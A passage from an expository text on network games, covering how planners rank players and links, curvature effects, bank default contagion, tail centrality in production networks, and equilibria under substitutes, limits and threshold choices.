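In the line, a planner who wants the largest sum of actions shifts the players in the ratio 1 : 1.33 : 1. A planner who wants the largest total payoff uses a ratio of 1 : 1.40 : 1 when the budget is tiny, and the ratio approaches 1 : 1.41 : 1 as the budget grows. The middle player gets slightly more under the total-payoff goal because an extra unit of action adds more to total payoff when the player is already very active. The difference is small here, but it can be large in networks where eigenvector centrality and reach diverge.

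Galeotti and colleagues also show how large the budget must be before the planner can ignore the other patterns. In the line, a budget of 5.3 guarantees that the first pattern alone achieves at least 99% of the best possible total payoff. The threshold rises steeply if the two largest eigenvalues are close together, as in a network of two communities with few links between them. The planner then has two nearly equally good patterns, and the initial standalone levels still matter.

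For substitutes, the last pattern in the table has the largest multiplier. A large budget should be used to raise the end players' standalone levels and lower the middle player's, because neighbours who all wanted to do more would discourage one another. (The model allows negative actions; otherwise the middle player would soon be stuck at zero.) Neither reach nor eigenvector centrality would suggest lowering any player's standalone level.

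The same patterns can help a planner shield the network from volatility. Under complements, shocks that hit all three players together, in the ratio 1 : 1.41 : 1, have a multiplier of 3.41, while opposite shocks to the two ends have a multiplier of 1. If preventing either kind costs the same, the planner should start with the common shocks. Scores for individual players cannot represent this priority, because it concerns combinations of shocks.

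If costs are proportional to the size of the shift rather than to its square, a planner who wants the highest total payoff should again spend everything on one player. Galeotti and colleagues warn that that player need not be the one with the highest Bonacich centrality.

### Changing the links

A planner can also change who responds to whom. Suppose player i starts responding to player j with weight 1. In the new equilibrium this adds α times j's action to what i wants to do, so it has the same effect as a shock of that size to i. But j's action may itself rise because of the new link. If j did x_j before, the new action solves

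new action of j = x_j + ℓ_ji × α × (new action of j),

and is therefore x_j/(1 − αℓ_ji). Multiplying by α and by i's reach gives the gain in total activity:

αv_i x_j/(1 − αℓ_ji).

The best new link makes a player i with a wide reach respond to a very active player j. The gain is larger if i already influences j, because the new link then closes a loop. For example, closing the chain into a ring makes player 1 respond to player 3. With standalone levels of 1, the formula gives a gain of 0.5 × 1.75 × 1.75/(1 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 1.75, which is the difference between the ring's total of 6 and the chain's 4.25. The new network must still have αr(W) below 1.

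Sun and colleagues use this equivalence between links and shocks to analyse any change in a symmetric network. They ask, for example, where to build a single two-way link between two separate networks if the aim is the largest sum of actions. With standalone levels of 1, a link between i and j adds

α(2v_i v_j + αℓ_jj v_i² + αℓ_ii v_j²)/(1 − α²ℓ_ii ℓ_jj).

A large diagonal entry lowers a player's inter-centrality for a given reach, but it makes the player more valuable as the end of a bridge, because influence that arrives over the bridge loops back to the player and crosses the bridge again. The best player to connect may therefore not be the one whose loss would do the most damage.

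In one of their examples, the planner can connect the hub of a star to either of two players in another network. At α = 0.25, the first player has a reach of 4.71 and a diagonal entry of 1.57, and the second has 4.68 and 1.60. The first has the wider reach and the higher inter-centrality, but a link to the second adds slightly more, 19.76 against 19.75. At α = 0.23, a link to the first adds more, 11.19 against 10.96. The second player's advantage at α = 0.25 is so small that choosing by reach would be good enough in this case.

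If all players have the same standalone level, moving an existing link provably raises total activity whenever the product of the reaches of the two players it would join is larger than the product for the two it joins now. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a move that fails it may still raise total activity.

The gain from adding a link also depends on which other links are added, so choosing the best single link first can rule out the best pair. Sun and colleagues start with two separate rings of four players each, with two-way links and α = 0.21. Total activity is initially 13.79. The best single link joins two opposite players in the same ring and raises the total to 15.47, while a link between the rings raises it to 15.42. The best pair of links joins one player to two neighbouring players in the other ring and raises the total to 17.75. Adding the best single link first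 gives a total of at most 17.71 after the second link.

A planner with one budget for changing both links and incentives faces these problems together. *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (2022) extends the analysis of Galeotti and colleagues to this case and finds that the best change in a link is closely related to the eigenvector centralities of the two players it joins.

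All these calculations assume that the remaining links stay as they are. People who lose a colleague may look for another, and a subsidy may attract new partners. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that people formed new links and dropped old ones after gaining access to formal credit. If the neighbours of a removed player form links with one another, they replace some of the walks that the removal cut, and total activity falls by less than the player's inter-centrality.

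## Does the ranking survive large shocks and curved responses?

In the three-player chain with f(z) = z/(2 + z), the Leontief matrix overstated the effect of a one-unit shock to player 1 by 61% but still ranked the players correctly. A shock to player 3 moves only player 3, the same shock to player 2 moves players 2 and 3, and the same shock to player 1 moves all three. Players 1, 2 and 3 therefore rank in that order for a positive shock of any size.

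In other networks the order can change. Suppose player A has one follower, who responds with weight 1, and player B has two followers, who each respond with weight 0.45. Nobody else responds to anyone. The slope of the same f at zero is ½, so A's reach is 1.5 and B's is 1.45. A shock of 1 has a total effect of 0.476 if it hits A and 0.473 if it hits B. With a shock of 3, the effects are 0.831 and 0.838, so B ranks first. The order switches at a shock of exactly 1.6. This happens because A's influence all falls on one follower, who is pushed further along the curve, where it is flatter, than either of B's followers.

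### Small shocks and ties

A shock of ε to player i has a first-order effect of αv_i ε, where α is the slope of f at zero. Curvature adds terms in ε² and higher powers. Halving the shock halves the first-order gap between two players but cuts the gap due to ε² to a quarter, so for small enough shocks the player with the higher v must rank first. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this holds for every interaction function. The ranking for small shocks can still depend on the slope of f at zero, because v depends on α, but it doesn't depend on the curvature.

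How small the shock must be depends on how much the two players' v differ. If they have the same v, the first-order terms cancel and the ε² terms determine their ranking, however small the shock, so players with equal reach can still differ in importance. In a regular network, everyone has the same v, so Bonacich centrality cannot rank the players.

### The second-order term

To see what breaks a tie, suppose that only f is curved and that the aggregate outcome is the sum of actions, X. A shock hits player r. As before, z_i is the quantity inside f for player i. It rises with the shock at the rate ℓ_ir, because the others' actions contribute the entry of αWL in row i and column r, the shock itself contributes the entry of I, and αWL + I = L. Differentiating x_i = f(z_i) twice with respect to the shock, and setting the shock to zero, gives

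∂²x_i/∂ε_r² = f″(0)ℓ_ir² + α(w_i1 ∂²x_1/∂ε_r² + … + w_in ∂²x_n/∂ε_r²).

This has the same form as the response rule, with the second derivatives in place of the actions and f″(0)ℓ_ir² in place of the standalone levels. The solution is therefore L times the column of those levels, and in the total each player m's level counts v_m times. The effect of the shock is

X ≈ αv_r ε + ½f″(0)(v_1 ℓ_1r² + … + v_n ℓ_nr²)ε².

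This is the part of Theorem 3 of Acemoglu and colleagues that applies to a shock to one player. The curvature of each player's response acts like a small extra shock, proportional to the square of how far the first shock moved that player, and this extra shock also spreads through the network.

In the chain, f″(0) is −½ and the sum in brackets for player 1 is 1.75 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.0625 = 2.19. For a shock of 0.1, the formula gives 0.0820, which is closer to the true effect of 0.0824 than the first-order prediction of 0.0875. But for a shock of 1, it gives 0.328, far below the true effect of 0.543. It also puts the switch between A and B at a shock of 0.5 instead of 1.6. The second-order term shows the direction in which curvature changes the ranking, but it is inaccurate for large shocks.

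When shocks hit two players i and j at once, the theorem includes an extra term with the products ℓ_mi ℓ_mj. The combined effect therefore differs from the sum of the two separate effects, and the difference is largest when both players influence the same players.

### Concentration centrality

In a regular network every v_m equals v, so the bracket becomes v times the sum of the squared entries in column r. The entries of every column have the same sum, v. Their squares add up to more when a few entries are large and the rest small. Acemoglu and colleagues define a player's concentration centrality, d_r, as the standard deviation of the entries in column r, and

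ℓ_1r² + … + ℓ_nr² = v²/n + n d_r².

(The chapter leaves out the factor n in front of the variance, which does not affect any ranking.)

Their Proposition 6 ranks players in a regular network by how much damage a small negative shock to each one does. A shock to the player with the higher d does more damage if f is concave, so that it flattens as z rises, and less if f is convex.

One of their examples is a regular network in which one player's links are spread evenly while everyone else interacts mainly with a few others. In a five-player version, which is small enough to solve, players 2 and 3 form one pair and players 4 and 5 another. Each responds to their partner with weight ¾ and to player 1 with weight ¼, and player 1 responds to each of the four with weight ¼. At α = 0.5 everyone has a reach of 2. The last two columns come from solving the game exactly with the concave function f(z)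 = z/(2 + z).

| Player | d | Sum of squared entries | Fall in total after a shock of −0.1 | Rise in total after a shock of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.356 | 1.432 | 0.1078 | 0.0934 |
| Each of the others | 0.434 | 1.744 | 0.1098 | 0.0921 |

The first-order prediction is 0.1 in every case. A bad shock to player 2 does slightly more harm than one to player 1, because it falls heavily on players 2 and 3, and a concave response steepens as actions fall. But a good shock to player 2 helps slightly less than one to player 1. Proposition 6 ranks players by the damage that bad shocks to them cause, so someone choosing whom to subsidise under a concave f should reverse the ranking.

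The choice of aggregate outcome can also break ties, even when f is a straight line. If the outcome is total payoff and actions start from zero, the effect of a shock is proportional to the sum of squared entries, so a shock to player 2 changes total payoff by 22% more than the same shock to player 1.

### Dense and sparse networks

Squared entries also determine which of two regular networks does better when everyone faces independent shocks that average zero. The first-order effects then average zero too, so the ranking depends on the second-order term. If f is concave, that term is negative, and a network loses less on average when its columns are more even. If f is convex, the ranking reverses.

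| Network, α = 0.5 | A column of L | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, two-way ring | 7/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 2 | 1.611 |
| Four players, complete | 8/7, 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 | 2 | 1.551 |
| Three players, one-way ring | 8/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 2 | 1.714 |
| Three players, complete | 6/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 2 | 1.760 |

In the four-player ring, each player responds to two neighbours, with weight ½ on each, while in the complete network each player responds equally to all the others. With f(z) = z/(2 + z) and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1, average total activity falls slightly further below normal in the ring than in the complete network, by about 0.0322 compared with 0.0310.

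Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when f is concave, the complete network does best among *symmetric* networks in which nobody responds to themselves. In a symmetric network, the squares of the entries of L add up to the sum of 1/(1 − αλ)² over the eigenvalues λ of W. One eigenvalue is 1, and the others add up to −1 because the diagonal of W is zero. Since 1/(1 − αλ)² is convex in λ, the sum is smallest when the other eigenvalues are all equal, as they are in the complete network. In the four-player ring, the other eigenvalues are 0, 0 and −1, so the sum is larger.

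The relationship between squared entries and eigenvalues depends on symmetry, and it does not hold in the three-player one-way ring. The ring has a lower sum of squares than the complete three-player network, even though it has half as many links. Part of a shock returns to its source after two steps in the complete network but takes three in the ring, so less of the influence builds up on the player who took the shock in the ring.

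### Banks that cannot pay

Bank defaults involve a response with sharp corners and shocks that are anything but small. In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, the banks have lent to one another. In the simplest case every bank owes the other banks F in total and has claims of F on them, of which bank j owes bank i the share w_ij. Each bank also has a cushion of a, the cash it has left from its other business after paying depositors and other senior creditors, who come first in line. If x_i is what bank i pays the other banks in total, then

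x_i = max{min{w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n + a + ε_i, F}, 0}.

A bank's payments to other banks have a ceiling, F, because no bank pays more than it owes, and a floor of zero. Between the two, a bank that receives a pound less pays out a pound less. At the ceiling, the missing pound comes out of the bank's cushion. At the floor, the bank already pays the other banks nothing, so its senior creditors bear the loss. A shock can therefore stop spreading at either limit, depending on its size.

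In an example with four banks, a = 1 and F = 10, a loss hits bank 1. In the pairs network, banks 1 and 2 lend only to each other, as do banks 3 and 4.

| Banks in default | Complete network | One-way ring | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 3.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Loss of 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After a loss of 3.5, bank 1 in the complete network falls 2.5 short of what it owes. Its three creditors lose about 0.83 each, which their cushions cover. In the ring, bank 2 bears the whole shortfall. It can absorb only 1, so it defaults too. Bank 3 also absorbs 1 and defaults, and bank 4 absorbs the remaining 0.5.

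A loss of 5 exceeds the four cushions combined. In the complete network and the ring, it uses up every cushion, all four banks default, and bank 1's senior creditors lose 1. In the pairs network, it reaches only two cushions, so the senior creditors lose 3 and banks 3 and 4 are unaffected.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the reversal is general if the banks owe one another enough. When the loss is below na, the sum of all the cushions, the complete network is the safest regular network and the ring is the most fragile. Above na, the complete network joins the ring as the most fragile, and networks with only weak links between groups of banks are safer. If p banks are hit at once, the threshold for each loss falls to na/p, so many moderate losses can have the same effect as one large one. A cap on how much one bank may lend to another therefore limits the damage from small shocks but may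 be counterproductive if the shocks are large.

In their handbook chapter, the same economists attribute the reversal to the curvature of the payment rule, which is concave around its ceiling and convex around its floor. Banks with ample cash operate near the ceiling, where dense links help. Heavy losses push them towards the floor, where the comparison between networks reverses, as it does for a smooth f.

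### Harmonic distance instead of centrality

The ranking of individual banks can reverse too. Let each player in the five-player network with two pairs be a bank, again with a = 1 and F = 10. The cushions add up to 5.

| Bank hit | Defaults after a loss of 4 | Defaults after a loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Any other bank | 3 | 3 |

All five banks have the same Bonacich centrality. Because bank 1 spreads the shortfall evenly over the other four banks' buffers, it is the least dangerous to the others after the smaller loss and the most dangerous after the larger one.

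For large losses, Acemoglu and colleagues replace centrality with what they call the harmonic distance. The distance from bank i to bank j is

m_ij = 1 + the sum of w_ik m_kj over every bank k other than j,

with m_jj = 0. It is also an average travel time. Start at bank i and keep moving from a bank to one of its debtors at random, with probabilities equal to the shares w. The harmonic distance is the average number of steps it takes to reach bank j.

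This distance follows from the payment rule. Suppose bank j pays nothing and every other bank defaults. Bank i then pays out its cushion and whatever it receives, so x_i is a plus the sum of w_ik x_k. The distance multiplied by a satisfies the same equation, so x_i = a m_ij. If some of the other banks pay in full instead, the ceiling can only lower the payments. Bank i must therefore default whenever its distance from bank j, m_ij, is below F/a.

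In the example, F/a is 10. The other four banks are all at a distance of 4 from bank 1, so they fail with it. Bank 3 is at a distance of 2.9 from bank 2, and bank 1 is at 7.4, so both fail if bank 2 does. Banks 4 and 5 are 11.4 away from bank 2 and survive. The most dangerous bank after a large loss is the one closest to all the others by this measure. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore criticise studies that use Bonacich or eigenvector centrality to identify systemically important banks, which would be appropriate only if banks' responses to one another were linear.

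The distance needs adjusting when banks differ in size. In the model's extension to unequal banks, a larger bank in the middle of a chain of debts protects those behind it. The model covers only losses on unsecured loans, but banks can also hurt one another without any loan between them, for example when one sells assets in a hurry and drives down the price of what the others hold.

### When one industry's share of the economy changes

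Production networks have no such floor or ceiling, but responses can still curve. To a first approximation, a productivity shock to an industry changes GDP in proportion to the industry's sales as a share of GDP, a result known as Hulten's theorem. The sales share is the counterpart of reach here. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* contrasts the American electricity industry with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 3% of GDP, so the approximation ranks them equally, but almost everyone would expect a collapse of the electricity supply to cost more than a collapse of Walmart.

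*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) works out the second-order effect. If a producer's sales share is the slope of log GDP with respect to its log productivity, the curvature is the rate at which that share changes as log productivity changes. Suppose productivity falls by 0.5 in logarithms, or 39%. With a constant share of 3%, GDP falls by about 1.5%. If electricity is hard to replace, its price rises faster than its use falls, so its share grows. If the share grew from 3% to 9% during the shock, it would average 6%, and GDP would fall by about 3%. Walmart's share could shrink instead, because its customers can shop elsewhere. If it fell from 3% to 1%, it would average 2%, and GDP would fall by about 1%.

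Of the two tied industries, the one that is harder to replace therefore ranks higher after a negative shock. It ranks lower after a positive shock, because cheaper electricity takes up a smaller share of spending and further improvements matter less. Baqaee and Farhi show that the size of these effects depends on details that don't matter at first order, including how easily firms can substitute one input for another, how industries are linked, and whether workers and capital can move.

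### Extreme shocks and tail centrality

Dew-Becker (2023), in *Tail Risk in Production Networks*, studies very large shocks by examining what happens to GDP as an industry's productivity falls towards zero, instead of using an approximation around the starting point. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a producer switches between inputs when their prices change. When the elasticity is 1, a producer spends a fixed share of its budget on each input, and the Leontief matrix gives the effect of a shock of any size. When it is below 1, an input that becomes scarce takes up a growing share of the budget. In the limit, that share is nearly the whole budget, and the producer's price follows the price of its scarcest input alone.

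Only the shortest route from the shocked industry to each of the others then matters. Let β_j be the share of consumer spending that goes to industry j, and α the share of inputs other than labour in costs. If all elasticities are below 1, then for each 1% of output that industry i loses, GDP eventually falls by this percentage:

β_1 α^d(1,i) + … + β_n α^d(n,i),

where d(j,i) is the smallest number of steps from supplier i to industry j. Dew-Becker defines an industry's left-tail centrality in the same way, but per unit of productivity lost instead of output. If every industry uses some of its own output, this just multiplies the formula by 1/(1 − α). Bonacich centrality adds up every walk and weights it by the strength of its links. In the tail, a link counts in full however weak it is, and every route but the shortest drops out.

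Large shocks can reverse the ranking. Suppose ten industries each receive a tenth of consumer spending, and α is 0.5. Each industry buys 5% of its materials from a common electricity supplier and 95% from its own specialist supplier. The suppliers use only labour. For small shocks, the electricity supplier has an effect of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and each specialist has an effect of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the specialists rank first. For very large shocks, the effects are 0.5 for the electricity supplier and 0.05 for each specialist, so the electricity supplier ranks first.

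However, the electricity supplier overtakes only after a very large shock. With an elasticity of ½, its productivity has to fall by 93%. Dew-Becker shows that halving the distance between the elasticity and 1 doubles the required fall in log productivity, so at ¾ productivity has to fall by 99.5%. At 0.1, it has to fall by 77%. Much smaller shocks are enough when firms cannot reallocate inputs in time. In one of Dew-Becker's simulations, with thirty equal sectors, an elasticity of 0.1 and no reallocation, a fall of about 30% brings the economy close to the limit. Shocks on the larger scale do happen. For example, natural gas futures in Europe rose fifty-fold between 2020 and 2022.

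Elasticities above 1 have the opposite effect, because a producer with good alternatives stops using the failing input and the negative shock spreads no further. If iron and steel could replace each other in every use, each would have a left-tail centrality of zero, no matter how many industries bought it.

Dew-Becker applies the measure to 379 American industries in 2012, assuming that all elasticities are below 1. Electricity ranks first, followed by trucking and legal services, which almost every industry buys. Hospitals are among the largest industries by sales, but a 1% loss of their output in the tail reduces GDP by only 0.06%, because they sell almost entirely to final users. The same loss at petroleum refineries reduces GDP by 0.40%. The correlation between effects near the starting point and effects in the tail is 0.20, although the paper's introduction says tail centrality and sales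 shares are about 60% correlated.

The calculation treats an input as essential if it makes up at least 0.5% of an industry's spending on materials, and leaves it out otherwise. Dew-Becker reports that the results are not very sensitive to this cut-off. But we cannot tell from spending data whether a factory could run without a given input, such as legal services. The tail ranking is most convincing for inputs like electricity, because a blackout stops production at once and nobody can arrange a substitute.

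## What happens when players offset one another, hit limits or choose yes or no?

Suppose α is −0.5 in the three-player chain, so each follower does half a unit less for every extra unit done by the player they respond to. A unit shock to player 1 then raises player 1's action by 1, lowers player 2's by 0.5 and raises player 3's by 0.25. The Leontief matrix is still a sum over walks, but walks of odd length now count negatively.

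| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, α = 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reach, α = −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute effects, α = −0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |

Player 3 now ranks first despite influencing nobody, because nobody offsets a shock to player 3. Individual actions can change a lot even when their sum does not. If a player has two followers who each respond with −0.5, a unit shock to that player changes all three actions but leaves the total unchanged. With a third such follower, a positive unit shock lowers the total by 0.5. The sum is the right measure for a planner who only wants to know how much the players provide together, but it is misleading for one who wants to know how much disruption a shock causes.

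Adding up absolute effects restores the original order in the chain. But unlike reach, the absolute effects of separate shocks cannot be added together. A shock of 1 to player 1 has a total absolute effect of 1.75, and a shock of 0.5 to player 2 has a total absolute effect of 0.75. If both shocks happen at once, their effects on players 2 and 3 cancel and only player 1 moves, so the combined total is 1 rather than 2.5.

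The absolute effects in the chain are as large as the effects under complements because only one walk connects any two players, so nothing cancels. Bramoullé and Kranton note that direct and indirect effects also reinforce each other in bipartite networks, where players form two groups and links run only between the groups. In other networks, they partly cancel. Among three friends who all respond to one another with weight 1, a unit shock to one of them has a total effect of 5 at α = 0.4. At α = −0.4, it raises the recipient's action by 1.30 and lowers each friend's by 0.37, for an absolute total of 2.04. The total is smaller because each friend cuts back in response to the recipient but has a reason to do more when the other friend cuts back.

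The ranking can also change in symmetric networks. Bramoullé and Kranton use the example of a line of five players with two-way links. At α = 0.3, reach is 1.66 at the ends, 2.19 next to them and 2.32 in the middle. At α = −0.3, it is 0.84, 0.55 and 0.67 at the same positions. The players next to the ends now rank last, because each has a neighbour with no other links, so nobody else softens that neighbour's response.

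### Why the lowest eigenvalue matters

When all actions are complements, a game may have no equilibrium if the spectral radius is too large. Substitutes cannot push one another's actions up without limit, but they can produce several equilibria. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) proved that a game of substitutes has exactly one equilibrium if W is symmetric, actions cannot be negative, and |α| times the absolute value of W's lowest eigenvalue is below 1. That eigenvalue is negative in any network with links, because W's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero.

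Suppose a disturbance z changes the players' actions, where z is an eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue λ. Their responses are αWz = αλz, which is in the same direction as the disturbance because α and λ are both negative. Some entries of z are positive and others negative, so one group does more and the other does less, which encourages the first group to do even more. The disturbance grows if αλ is above 1. If everyone's action rises together instead, everyone wants to cut back, which counteracts the disturbance.

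The proof uses a single function that all the players act as if they were maximising:

φ = (b_1 x_1 + … + b_n x_n) − ½(x_1² + … + x_n²) + ½α × (the sum of w_ij x_i x_j over all i and j).

Because W is symmetric, the slope of φ in x_i is b_i − x_i + α(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n), which is also the slope of player i's payoff. The condition on the lowest eigenvalue makes φ curve downward in every direction, so φ has only one peak and the game has only one equilibrium.

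Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players with three links each. In the two-sided network, each of the three players on one side is linked to all three on the other. The prism is two triangles, with each corner of one linked to the matching corner of the other. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 in the two-sided network and −2 in the prism, so a unique equilibrium is certain up to an interaction strength of 1/3 and 1/2, respectively. When one player in the two-sided network does more, the three who respond are not linked to one another, so each cuts back in full. In the prism, two of the three are linked and share the adjustment.

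Reach does not capture this difference, because every player in both networks has a reach of 1/(1 + 3|α|), which is 0.45 at α = −0.4. With standalone levels of 1, both networks also have an equilibrium in which everyone does 0.45. This equilibrium is stable in the prism but not in the two-sided network, where, if the players adjust gradually, a tiny positive shock to one player sends that player's side to about 1 and the other side to 0. The Leontief matrix still exists for the two-sided network, but it implies that a positive unit shock lowers the recipient's own action by 0.09.

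Removing a link can make a network less stable. Cutting one particular side of a triangle in the prism changes the lowest eigenvalue from −2 to −2.22, because the network becomes more two-sided. Adding links between distant places can also reduce stability. In another example by Bramoullé and colleagues, eight firms in two towns can use one another's research. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 if every firm has a link to the other town, and −2.24 if only half of them do and the other new links are local. At α = −0.4, stable outcomes in the first network concentrate the research in a few firms, while in the second every firm does some.

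Players who respond in rounds do not always reach the equilibrium, even when it is unique. Suppose three friends have α = −0.6 and standalone levels of 1. The lowest eigenvalue is −1, so the equilibrium, 0.45 each, is unique. But if all three start at zero and respond at the same time, they keep alternating between 1 and 0. If they take turns, they approach 0.45. The Neumann series also diverges, because the spectral radius is 2 and 0.6 × 2 is greater than 1, but the inverse still correctly gives the effect of a small shock. The spectral radius check is therefore stricter than necessary for substitutes in a symmetric network. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, show more generally that the lowest-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee that simultaneous rounds converge.

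### Floors and ceilings

A player stuck at a limit does not pass on small shocks, so Bramoullé and Kranton compare such a player to a dam. To find the effect of a small shock, we delete the stuck players' rows and columns from W and compute the Leontief matrix for the remaining players.

In one of their examples, two groups of four players have complementary actions, with α = 0.25 and standalone levels of 1. Everyone responds to everyone else in their own group, and two connecting players, one from each group, also respond to each other. Without limits, the connecting players choose 6.67 and the others 5.33. With a ceiling of 6, the connecting players choose 6 and the others 5. A small shock to a non-connecting player then changes the actions of only the three players in that group who are below the ceiling, and its total effect drops from 5.33 to 2.

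The ceiling blocks positive shocks of any size but only small negative ones. Without it, each connecting player would choose 6.25, which is 0.25 above the ceiling. A positive shock elsewhere in the group raises that preferred choice further, so the actual choice stays at the ceiling. A negative shock of more than 0.5 pushes the preferred choice below the ceiling, and the connecting player then responds. The other group is unaffected until the negative shock exceeds 1.75. Its connecting player also prefers a choice 0.25 above the ceiling, and that preference falls by only 0.25 for each unit the first connecting player drops, so the first must drop by a full unit before the second moves.

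Under substitutes, the set of free players can change more than once as a shock grows. Suppose a hub and three outer players respond to one another with α = −0.5, all standalone levels are 1, and nobody can go below zero. The outer players each choose 1. The hub would choose 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 without the limit, so it chooses 0.

| Size of a positive shock to the hub | Who is free to move | Effect of each further unit on the total |
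|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The outer players | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Everyone | −2 |
| Above 1 | The hub | 1 |

The Leontief matrix for all four players gives only the middle row. An outer player's reach for a small shock is 1, because the hub is already at zero and cannot cut back, but the matrix would put it at 2.

Limits can also make a common shock affect similar people very differently. Bramoullé and colleagues model crime among two separate groups of three friends, where friends lower one another's costs but all six people compete for opportunities. At a moderate cost of crime, each person commits 0.041 units. When the cost rises, so does the value of having criminal friends. In the stable outcomes, one group stops and each member of the other commits 0.042 units, slightly more than before. Total crime falls by about half, but the model does not determine which group stops.

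### When a game with limits has one equilibrium

Parise and Ozdaglar describe equilibrium in a way that covers free and stuck players together. Let F_i(x) be player i's action minus the best response that player would choose without limits:

F_i(x) = x_i − α(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n) − b_i.

It is zero for a free player, zero or more for a player at the floor, and zero or less for a player at the ceiling. The actions x are therefore an equilibrium exactly when

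F_1(x)(y_1 − x_1) + … + F_n(x)(y_n − x_n) ≥ 0

for every set of actions y that the limits allow. This is a variational inequality. If x and y are both equilibria, we can write the inequality once for each and add the two. With d for the column of differences y − x, the result is that d multiplied entry by entry with (I − αW)d, and summed, cannot be positive. If this sum is positive for every d other than zero, x and y must be the same. Parise and Ozdaglar use a slightly stronger version of this condition, called strong monotonicity, which also guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

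For symmetric networks, the test reduces to the earlier conditions on the lowest eigenvalue for substitutes and the spectral radius for complements. For asymmetric networks, Bramoullé and colleagues note that one can apply the lowest-eigenvalue condition to the average of W and its transpose. The earlier row-sum check also works here if each player's responses, ignoring their signs, add up to less than one. Parise and Ozdaglar show that rounds of responses then reach the equilibrium, whether the players move together or in turn.

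Either test can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose nine players each respond with weight 1 to a hub that responds to nobody. The equilibrium is unique for any α, because the hub decides alone and each other player then has a single best response. But the averaged-matrix test passes only if |α| is below 2/3, and the row-sum test passes only up to 1.

Melo's *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (2018) also uses the lowest eigenvalue, without assuming a particular form of payoff. But Parise and Ozdaglar give a counterexample in which players differ in how strongly they respond. In it, the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds but strong monotonicity fails. They use a weaker property to show that the equilibrium is still unique.

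Even a unique equilibrium can respond to shocks with kinks. In their sensitivity analysis, Parise and Ozdaglar guarantee a well-defined response to small shocks if every player at a limit strictly wants to go beyond it, because the same players then stay at their limits after any small enough shock. In the star with α = −0.5, this condition fails when the shock to the hub is exactly 0.5. The hub would then choose zero even without the limit. A slight increase in the shock therefore moves everyone and a slight decrease moves nobody, so a single Leontief matrix cannot describe both responses.

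The variational inequality also limits how far the equilibrium can move when the set of free players changes. If we measure the shock and the change in actions by the square root of the sum of their squared entries, the change in this star is at most 7.5 times the shock. In the middle row of the table, the change is 5.3 times the shock. Parise and Ozdaglar prove such bounds for general network games, and also for changes in the links if actions have upper and lower limits.

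### All-or-nothing choices

Many decisions allow no adjustment by degrees, such as whether to join a protest or adopt a technology. Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, study games of complements in which each player chooses 0 or 1. With the linear-quadratic payoff, choosing 0 yields nothing and choosing 1 yields b_i − ½ plus α times the weighted sum of the others' actions. Player i therefore chooses 1 if

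w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n ≥ (½ − b_i)/α.

The right-hand side is the player's threshold. When players choose yes or no, a shock either passes on at full size or stops. In the chain with α = 0.5 and every b_i at 0.1, each threshold is 0.8 and nobody acts. Raising player 1's b by 0.3 changes nothing. Raising it by 0.5 makes player 1 act, then player 2, then player 3, so the total rises by 3. If player 2's b were −0.1, their threshold would be 1.2 and the cascade would stop at player 1.

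Such games often have several equilibria. When everyone has the same threshold k, one can find the largest equilibrium by starting with all players acting, removing those whose links to the remaining players have a total weight below k, and repeating until nobody else drops out. The players who remain form the *k-core*. A player's peeling value is the highest k for which the player belongs to the k-core. When thresholds differ, Langtry and colleagues divide the weights of each player's links by that player's threshold, with an adjustment for players who need no encouragement. In the largest equilibrium, the players who act are those with a peeling value of at least 1 in this adjusted network.

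Peeling values can rank players differently from reach. One example is a network with a hub linked to five outer players and a separate triangle, where all links are two-way and have weight 1. At α = 0.2 the hub has a reach of 2.5 and each member of the triangle has 1.67, but the hub's peeling value is 1 and theirs is 2. If every player needs two active neighbours, the outer players drop out because they have only one link each, which leaves the hub with no active neighbours. The members of the triangle can all stay active because each is linked to the other two.

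Langtry and colleagues find similar reversals in a single connected network with different thresholds. Player A has the highest peeling value but the second-lowest Bonacich centrality, which in their paper measures exposure. Player E has the highest Bonacich centrality but a middling peeling value. When actions are continuous, E is the key player, and its inter-centrality is more than 50% above player D's and more than double player B's. When choices are yes-or-no, the key players are B and D. If either is removed, only A still acts, and A would act regardless of the others.

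A player's peeling value shows whether the player will act, so its closest counterpart in the continuous game is the equilibrium action. A high value does not by itself make a player's shock spread far, since A has the highest value and is not a key player. Finding the effect of a shock requires following the cascade. In the same network, player C has a peeling value of exactly 1, so the slightest negative shock makes C stop, then F, then E. By contrast, deleting the link between B and D changes nobody's choice.

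The effect of a shock also depends on what the other players prefer. Bramoullé and Kranton note that a positive shock to one player spreads only when the others are close to switching. It does not spread if they are strongly against acting or already act. The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique if every player's own preference outweighs any possible influence from the others, but then no shock spreads.

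When players' actions are substitutes, a yes-or-no choice can reverse the direction of the total effect. Suppose nine people are each friends with a tenth person but not with one another, and all ten want to read a book that friends can lend. If the tenth person owns a copy, the others don't need to buy one. If that person loses interest and gets rid of it, each of the nine buys a copy, and the number of copies rises from one to nine.

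## How far can the ranking be trusted when the network is measured with error?

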